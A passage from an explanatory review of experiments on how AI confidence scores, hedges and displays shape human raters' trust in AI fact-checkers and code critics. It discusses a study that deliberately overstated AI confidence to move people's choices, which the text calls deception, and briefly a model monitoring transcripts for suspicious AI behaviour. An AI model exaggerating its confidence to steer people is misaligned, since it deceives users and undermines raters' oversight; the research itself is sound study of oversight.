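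Participants also rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness in the miscalibrated cases. But the gap is small enough that a different mix of confidence labels could explain it, since people rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87.

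The 2-point gain probably understates how much misleading labels could harm raters' judgments. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so most participants had no correct answer that bad advice could change. A false alarm marked "high confidence" does more harm to a rater who correctly thinks a function is fine.

### Learning what a score really means

A proper test of calibration changes the level of the scores but keeps their order. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran such a test with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information. After each round, participants found out whether they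 had judged correctly, which gave them a chance to learn.

The AI was right half the time in all four groups. In the standard group, its scores centred on about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong, so 50% was the best cutoff for telling the two apart. In the overconfident group, the centres moved up to about 88% and 50%, and the best cutoff was about 75%. In the underconfident group, they moved down by the same amount on the log-odds scale. In the fourth group, the scores were reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In every group, someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time.

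| AI's scores | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, a consistent bias in the scores no longer made people's decisions worse. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they accepted 92% of its right answers.

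Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If $c$ is the displayed confidence and $v$ is the person's own estimate that the AI is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to differences between scores. After each round, the person compares $v$ with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and moves both numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the overconfident group, average $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while $w$ rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.8. With these averages, the formula converts a displayed 60% to about a 70% chance that the AI is right at the start and about 32% at the end. For a displayed 90%, the chance rises from about 87% to nearly 99%.

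The two numbers help explain why the warning about city photos failed. People using an overconfident AI should trust it less in general and also pay closer attention to the differences between its scores. People learned to do both from fifty rounds of feedback, but a sentence saying that the AI is overconfident, along with ten practice photos, seems mainly to have lowered trust. People may also have had little to learn from the Singapore scores, since the design did not require answers with higher scores to be right more often.

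Participants had much more trouble learning to use reversed scores. In that group, 44% failed to learn (Li and Steyvers set the threshold at 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds), compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed ended with an average $w$ of almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped using the scores instead of learning to reverse them. If a critic's confidence is reversed for some class of flaws, such as subtle bugs that it identifies correctly but marks as doubtful, many raters could end up ignoring its scores for that class.

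Real rating work gives raters far less to learn from than the experiment did. Participants learned the truth within a second or so, and the scores were almost perfectly informative. Someone rating AI-written code may never find out whether a flagged flaw was real. A rating team could provide some of this feedback by mixing in flags that experts have already checked and showing raters the verdicts. The experiment suggests that a few dozen such flags might be enough when the bias is steady and the scores reliably separate real flaws from false alarms, but it doesn't show how many would be needed with a noisier critic.

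### Trust after a few confident mistakes

A critic's faults may also come in bursts, such as when it encounters an unfamiliar programming library. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions with an AI's answer and confidence, judged each answer right or wrong, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the AI was right and won or lost their stake. The questions were fictional, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers.

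One group saw ordinary answers throughout. Another saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. Afterwards, the second group bet less than the first (about 5 cents on average, compared with 7), judged fewer answers correctly (78%, compared with 89%) and earned less per question (4.0 cents, compared with 5.2).

A third group saw five *right* answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. These harmed people's bets less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question, nearly as low as after the confident mistakes.

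Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Later earnings per question | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single mistake had no statistically clear effect on betting. After five mistakes, people eventually used the scores to judge answers almost as well as those who had seen no mistakes, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less.

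That caution lowered expected winnings because wins and losses were equal, so anyone more than 50% sure would do best on average by betting the full 10 cents. A rater has no bet to reduce, and the nearest equivalent is probably extra checking. This takes time but may also catch more false alarms, so the lost earnings don't necessarily mean worse ratings.

The ordinary answers also made the mistakes unusually jarring. The AI's confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any ordinary answer above 55% was certain to be right. These scores weren't strictly calibrated either, since an answer shown at 60% was right 100% of the time. Participants had ten questions to learn that high-confidence answers were always right, and then saw five in a row that were wrong. A calibrated critic raises occasional confident false alarms from the start, so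 one more should be less of a shock.

This may be why people recovered slowly here but adapted well to Li and Steyvers's overconfident AI. That AI was wrong in the same way throughout, so one adjustment was enough. In the betting game, the meaning of the scores changed for five questions and then changed back, and participants couldn't know whether it would happen again.

Mistrust also spread to other kinds of questions. In another version of the game, which mixed trivia with mathematics, the AI made confident mistakes on only one of the two. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. If raters react to AI critics in the same way, a critic's run of confident false alarms about security could make them doubt its flags about arithmetic too. Showing raters a separate track record for each type of flaw might limit this spread.

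### Overstating confidence on purpose

People often give an AI's advice too little weight, and deliberately showing confidence scores that are too high might correct for that. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing incomes from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants moved a slider to show which answer they favoured and how strongly, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move the slider again.

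The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. In the first round of data collection, advice that was about 80% accurate raised people's accuracy from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%. People would have done better if they had copied the advice, but they moved the slider in only about half the cases.

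Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, with one part predicting whether someone would move the slider and another predicting how far. They then searched for the display rule that would make the simulated people's final answers best. The rule had the form

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}},$$

where $A$ is the log-odds of the AI's original probability. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the display doesn't change. Raising $\beta$ to 1 turns 60% into about 80% and 90% into about 96%, and nothing in the AI's favoured answer falls below 73%. The rule never changes which answer the AI recommends, and it keeps more confident answers ahead of less confident ones. It gives up calibration but keeps discrimination.

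The best rule in the simulation had a large $\beta$, so it almost eliminated hesitant advice. When Vodrahalli and colleagues tried it on new participants in the United States, final accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, they tested two tasks with 50 people each, and accuracy was higher with the exaggerated scores than with the original ones, by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant.

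Overstating confidence helped because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. In the final experiments, the advice was right about 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, while people alone were right 64% and 71% of the time. The gains were larger on these two tasks than on sarcasm and income, where the advice was right 78% of the time. In the city-photo experiments from Singapore, the AI was only five percentage points more accurate than people, and overconfidence made them perform worse.

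In one of Vodrahalli and colleagues' theoretical examples of a single decision, a person follows the AI only when its displayed confidence is more than 10 points above their own, and is right just 49% of the time when they feel 70% sure. If the AI disagrees and displays its accurate confidence of 75%, this person keeps their own answer. If it displays 81% instead, they switch, and their chance of being right rises from 49% to 75%. Understating the AI's confidence can help in the same way when the person is the better judge. To choose between overstating and understating, the designer has to know how accurate the person is at each level of confidence and how they react to each score.

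Such knowledge is hard to get, and it goes out of date. Participants in these experiments never learned which of the AI's answers were wrong, so they could not discover the exaggeration. Li and Steyvers's participants, who did get feedback, had largely compensated for an overconfident AI within 50 rounds, and would presumably have adjusted for deliberate exaggeration too. Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that their findings don't contradict the earlier result, since Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how trust changes over time. That is fair, but the long-term effects matter most to anyone who employs raters for months.

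The exaggeration is also a form of deception, as Vodrahalli and colleagues concede. They say the method isn't ready for practical use, and they did not test it on experts. Fregosi and colleagues object that it could worsen over-reliance in high-stakes work. Whoever runs an AI could also use exaggerated confidence to steer people towards choices that serve someone else. Exaggerated scores may also distort people's own confidence, which *As Confidence Aligns* found drifted towards the AI's.

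Developers can make more honest adjustments, such as the recalibration that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tried in their card game. A developer who wants raters to accept more flags at 70% can also leave the score unchanged and tell them to accept any such flag unless they find a specific reason not to.

For flagged flaws, the conditions that favour exaggerating confidence will often be missing. If only 30 of a critic's 100 flags are real, a rater who doubts a flag is usually right, and exaggerated scores would lead the rater to accept more false alarms. If 95% of the flags are real, the scores are already high without exaggeration. The Vodrahalli rule changes middling scores most, and the flags with those scores most need checking. With $\beta = 1$, a 55% warning about the division on line 14 would appear as 77%. A rater who accepted the warning because of the higher score would not read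 on to find the filter that makes it a false alarm.

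## Confidence expressed in words and in numbers

A critic could mark the division on line 14 as "probably a bug", "high confidence" or "85%". Words are easy to read and don't suggest more precision than the critic has, but readers attach very different probabilities to the same word. The coarseness of words matters little, since Agarwal's fact-checkers did as well with three rounded probabilities as with exact ones.

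The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, officially defines its likelihood terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms. They showed 223 people 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them reworded, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also open the table of definitions, and the rest saw a numeric range beside each term.

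| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without a range | Median reading with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Interpretations varied widely around the medians. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the text gave no ranges, 53% of readings fell outside the official definition, compared with 41% when it included them. Being able to look up the definitions helped only a little.

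The figures for the two "unlikely" terms may exaggerate the problem, because half of those sentences contained a second negative, such as "unlikely that there has not been". But misreadings of this size would change which flags a rater checks. Under the earlier 20% cutoff, a rater would check a flag labeled "very unlikely to be a bug" if they read the phrase as 33%, but skip it if they read it as 10%.

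A later survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. According to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's news report on the survey, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the terms as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

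Changing the definitions of terms to match how people already use them can help about as much as printing the definitions. Budescu and his colleagues used American responses to work out what people naturally mean by each term, then set new cutoffs to match. About 40% of British and Australian interpretations agreed with the new cutoffs, compared with 26% for the official ones. The developer of a critic could likewise find out which phrase raters already take to mean 80% and use it.

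It is hard to guess how much people will rely on an answer from the confidence phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's trivia answer after different opening phrases. The share was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases are weak evidence of a real effect.

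The event itself can also be vague. Budescu and colleagues found that people assigned higher probabilities to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They advise defining the event precisely before giving its probability. For example, replacing "probably a bug" with "line 14 probably crashes for a customer with no orders" removes the question of what counts as a bug, though "probably" is still vague.

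### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in an AI's answers. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One group saw only plain answers. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The hedges were placed at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

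| What participants saw | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant.

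The two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so this doesn't show that the first person works better. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect. Agreement in that group fell from 84.7% on plain answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. In the first-person group it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant.

In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on plain ones, so the gain in accuracy didn't come mainly from the hedged answers. Frequent hedging seems to have made people warier of the AI in general, which helped because the AI was right only half the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* similarly concludes from research on hedging that it can lower overall reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

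An exploratory breakdown by Kim and colleagues allows a rough estimate of when a hedge is worthwhile. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge cut people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, hedging it therefore changes expected accuracy by

$$-11.7\,p + 15.2\,(1-p)$$

percentage points, which is a gain only if $p$ is below about 0.57. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a cutoff of about 0.74. By this estimate, a critic should hedge a flag that it scores at 40% but not one at 85%. The cutoffs would be lower for raters who are worse at checking than people with a search engine.

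The two wordings also gave people different ideas about where the doubt came from. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% with impersonal hedges). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A rater who reads "it's unclear whether this crashes" might conclude that nobody can tell, even if reading the rest of the program would settle it. But first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

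### What readers infer from a model's prose

Text conveys confidence even when it contains no hedge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence readers inferred from its explanations. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all well behind current models. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

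The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, not much better than guessing. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. Some of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread evenly over the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who reasonably expected a chatbot to do better would look overconfident. The choice of questions less easily explains why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

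A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers gave the most credence to "I am sure", less to "I am somewhat sure", and the least to "I am not sure". They also gave more credence to longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. A critic could therefore make its flags more believable by padding them, without changing their scores.

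Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording follows its internal confidence $p$. The rule was

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are cutoffs. They kept only the responses in which a participant happened to have seen the wording that the rule would choose. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. No participant saw matched wording throughout, so the effect might be larger once people learned that the hedges meant something.

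Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in Zhang's income experiment, knowing that the AI might be wrong didn't help people find the right answer.

Prompting a model to sound unsure can also change what it writes about the problem. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible once they are stuck. A critic given a similar instruction might invent a reason for doubt and send the rater to the wrong part of the program. It would be safer to write the flag first and then adjust only the phrase that states its probability.

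### Direct comparisons

The largest experiment to compare words with percentages found little difference between them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, either plain or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw "85%" or "30%", or a sentence in the answer that expressed confidence or doubt, with icons for the sources.

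On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The format used to show confidence had no significant effect on these ratings or on the gap between them. People reported slightly more trust with plain labels than with percentages, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. These were opinions about a single answer, and the experiment didn't test which answers people would act on.

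Eight interviews by the same team suggest that numbers are less clear than they look. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A rater could misread "85%" on a flag in the same ways, so "85% likely to be a real bug" would be clearer.

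Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025), in *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, found larger differences in an experiment with 441 non-experts. Numbers helped people spot the AI's errors, but people relied on its advice far less than the stated certainty warranted. Words led to more reliance and a greater risk of over-reliance. Showing both increased reliance further and also increased blind trust. Printing a range beside every term, as Budescu advises, therefore makes the term easier to understand but may not improve decisions. The same may be true of combined displays such as "low (65%)", used in a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, and "I am 60% confident that...". Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* offers designers the second as an example but warns that such measures can backfire.

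People don't always rely more on confidence expressed in words. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on risky choices without AI, people valued options with a medium or high chance of success less when they saw the chance in words rather than numbers. A rater might similarly give "likely" less weight than "75%".

The effect may depend on which scores end up in the same category. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people match customer emails to prewritten replies that an AI had ranked. Half saw decimal scores, and half saw traffic lights, which group scores into a few levels, much like the labels in the logic-puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues. For one email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had yellow lights. The second reply was right, and 45 of the 51 people who saw lights chose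 it, compared with 35 of the 53 who saw decimals. For another email, the top reply scored 0.50 with a yellow light, and the next scored 0.24 with a red one. This time, 51 of the 53 people who saw decimals chose correctly, compared with 43 of the 51 who saw lights.

Markus and colleagues suggest that people decide for themselves when two options show the same light, whereas with decimals one option always scores higher. That fits the first email. On the second, the red light may have looked like a rejection, while 0.24 still looked possible. Verbal labels can also create or hide differences. If "possible" covers 40% to 60%, flags at 43% and 57% get the same label, but a cutoff at 50% would give them different ones.

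The format also affects how well a model reports its confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numeric scale, where it mostly chose the top value. People may have a similar weakness with numbers. In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, people's verbal confidence ratings distinguished their right choices from their wrong ones more reliably than their numeric ratings did.

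Training can largely remove the difference between how well models express confidence in words and in numbers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to predict its confidence as a number did about as well as models trained to use hedging phrases. A developer can therefore estimate confidence by whatever method works best and choose the display to suit the rater.

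### Confident prose beside a low score

A flag might read "This function will crash for customers with no orders" next to a confidence score of 30%. Such mismatches are likely when the score comes from the model's internal probabilities and the wording doesn't reflect them. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and how certain it was internally.

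Nobody seems to have tested directly whether raters believe the wording or the score when the two conflict. A proper test would combine assertive and hedged prose with high and low scores, on both real flags and false alarms, and record which flags people accept, dismiss or check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone to AI reasoning, both with and without errors, but did not test tone against a displayed score.

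The experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closest to testing a conflict between wording and score. Their "30%" appeared under answers written in plain, assertive prose, such as one ending "Easy care for a stylish plant". Across all the formats, moving from high to low confidence lowered rated accuracy by 0.15 points, less than 4% of the scale's range. For people who saw percentages, the displayed confidence had fallen by 55 percentage points. The score seems to have mattered little compared with the text and what people already knew. But no group saw 30% beside a hedged answer, so the experiment can't show how much the conflict mattered. Given the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found, a rater with a long, detailed flag might discount the score even more.

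Sometimes the words and the number only seem to conflict. The critic may be almost certain that line 14 fails for a customer with no orders, but unsure whether such a customer can reach it. The prose then describes the failure, and the 30% is the chance that it can happen. A better flag would read: "Line 14 divides by zero if a customer with no orders reaches it. There is a 30% chance that nothing earlier filters these customers out." This wording follows the advice of Budescu and colleagues to say where the uncertainty comes from, so the rater knows what to look for.

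Developers could also screen automatically for flags whose wording doesn't match their confidence scores. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) built a dataset of answers phrased with different degrees of confidence and labelled by human annotators. A classifier trained on such data could estimate how confident each flag sounds and pick out those where the estimate is far from the score.

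Rewriting the explanation to match the critic's confidence score makes sense only if the score is reliable. If the critic assigns 90% confidence to a false alarm, the rewrite would make a tentative explanation sound confident, and the rater would lose a visible reason to check it.

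## Google DeepMind's study of assisted fact-checking raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters to judge whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate, with help from another AI. This is a rater's actual job, whereas most of the experiments so far asked people to guess incomes, name cities or solve puzzles. The study is therefore the closest test yet of showing scores to people who evaluate AI output.

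The AI judged whole sentences "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the confidence score applied to that verdict. An "inaccurate" verdict works much like a flag, while an "accurate" one is closer to a critic finding nothing wrong. The main results pool the two, so they don't show whether raters treat a low-confidence "inaccurate" verdict differently from a low-confidence "accurate" one.

### The sentences and the fact-checking model

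The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for each, picked out word-for-word quotes as evidence, explained whether the quotes supported the claims, and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were. Working alone, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly.

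The human raters, whom the team recruited online, could also search the web. In the first wave, individual raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters was right 84.7%.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence. They discarded runs with a badly formatted output, which left about 33 per sentence, and took the majority verdict. The confidence score is the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict:

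$$c = \frac{\text{runs that agree with the majority verdict}}{\text{correctly formatted runs}}$$

If 24 of 33 runs label a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with 73% confidence. With only two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 50%.

This method doesn't require the model's internal probabilities or its own stated confidence. But it measures consistency, which tracks accuracy only if the model's mistakes vary from run to run. If every search turns up the same mistaken web page, all 33 runs may agree on a wrong verdict, giving it a confidence score of 100%. The scores were fairly well calibrated on these sentences. For example, when they fell between 50% and 62%, the AI was right about 60% of the time.

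Each score is also noisy. A score of $c$ from $n$ independent runs has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, or about 8 points for a score of 62% from 33 runs. Scores near the bottom of the range are also too high. A fact-checker equally likely to give either verdict would still average about 57%, because one verdict usually gets a few extra runs by chance.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers may work much worse on other kinds of oversight. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, sampled 20 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 191 questions, apparently the ones where the model was least confident, measures of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.73. On transcripts where the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the AUROC was 0.51,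 no better than guessing. That figure is uncertain because only 30 of the 306 transcripts had the individual answers needed to measure agreement, but a combined confidence score available for all 306 did no better.

Agreement is harder to count for flags than for yes-or-no verdicts, because someone has to decide whether two flags are the same. One run of a critic might flag the division on line 14, and another might flag the missing filter that lets customers without orders reach it. Xu and colleagues grouped free-text answers by meaning before counting them, and a critic's developer could do the same with flags.

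### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues first used the AI's confidence score to decide which sentences people would rate, without showing the score to anyone. If the AI's confidence was above 62%, its verdict stood; otherwise, people rated the sentence. The same kind of arrangement, confidence-based routing, worked best for Agarwal's fact-checkers.

Routing improves on the AI alone by

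$$\text{gain} = s\,(h - a),$$

where $s$ is the share of sentences that go to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the accuracy of the people and of the AI on those sentences. In the first wave, 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) went to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. The gain was therefore 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which raised the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. People also had to rate only about one sentence in seven.

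The formula also shows that routing cannot correct the mistakes an AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. Raters never saw the other 125 or so, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly. In a later wave, new ratings with the same cutoff gave 90.3%. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on one lucky set of ratings, but the later wave reused the same sentences and AI scores.

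The total reached 91.3% when raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotes but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Some of the extra two points may come from practice rather than the evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The team collected these ratings later than the unassisted ones and let people from earlier experiments take part again, so many of the raters had more experience with the task. A separate experiment, described below, tests the effect of the evidence more fairly because its groups ran at the same time.

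Two follow-up studies, both led by Jain, suggest that routing helps only on some tasks. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with human raters on questions from eight datasets, using separate questions to set the cutoffs. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the 180 factual questions that people could look up, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, a difference of only three questions.

The gain formula explains the weak overall result. Routing helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on questions where the AI is unsure. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. The raters were clearly ahead on only three of the eight datasets, including the factual lookups (45% to 30%), and those three accounted for 36 of the 122 questions.

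*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) had a more promising starting point. On 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, a majority vote of people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so a router that always picked the better source for each item would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Recalibrating the scores didn't fix this, because better calibration doesn't necessarily make scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

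### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

The 280 doubtful sentences still need good human ratings, and Jain and colleagues wanted to know what the raters should see. They split a pool of raters into ten separate groups, with about 72 active people in each. The groups rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. One group had no AI help. The others saw:

- search results only;
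- search results and the quotes selected from them (the "evidence" display);
- the verdict only;
- the verdict and the confidence score, for example "low (65%)";
- the full output (search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict) without the confidence score;
- the full output with the confidence score;
- two further combinations that left out the verdict, each shown to its own group;
- a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

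A notice warned raters that the AI could be wrong. For groups that saw the score, the instructions described it as the likelihood that the AI's verdict was correct.

On the 280 most doubtful sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. (The paper gives 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits its other results.) The evidence display raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone, 69.8% with the full output without a score, and 64.9% with the debate.

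These averages combine large effects in opposite directions, so the next table splits the results by whether the AI's verdict was right. Figures marked "about" are approximate conversions from the paper's regression coefficients.

| What raters saw | Raters correct when AI was right | Raters correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | about 78% or more | about 53–57% |
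| Verdict and confidence | about 78% or more | about 53% |
| Full output without confidence | 86% | about 43% |
| Full output with confidence | 84% | about 46% |

Jain and colleagues say a display causes over-reliance if raters who see it are less accurate than unassisted raters when the AI is wrong. By this standard, the full output caused a great deal of over-reliance, with or without the score. It raised accuracy when the AI was right by nearly as much as it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, so average accuracy barely changed.

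The balance depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a display adds $g$ points to raters' accuracy when the AI is right and costs them $l$ points when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability $p$, the display helps on average when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l.$$

For the full output without a score, $g$ is about 15 and $l$ about 18, so the AI has to be right roughly 55% of the time for the display to be worthwhile. It was right about 60% of the time on the doubtful sentences, just above that threshold. It was right far more often on typical sentences, so the same display could look much better in a test without routing. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend testing a display on the cases that raters will receive.

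The evidence display avoided this trade-off, significantly improving ratings when the AI was right and doing no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. This may be because the AI sometimes found a useful page but misread it, and a rater who saw only the page could still reach the right answer. The debate also did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, but it didn't help when the AI was right. It was by far the longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored it.

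Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance either. In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On sentences that the AI got wrong, raters without help were right 67.1% of the time, compared with about 40% for raters who saw the full output without the score.

### Whether the confidence score caused harm

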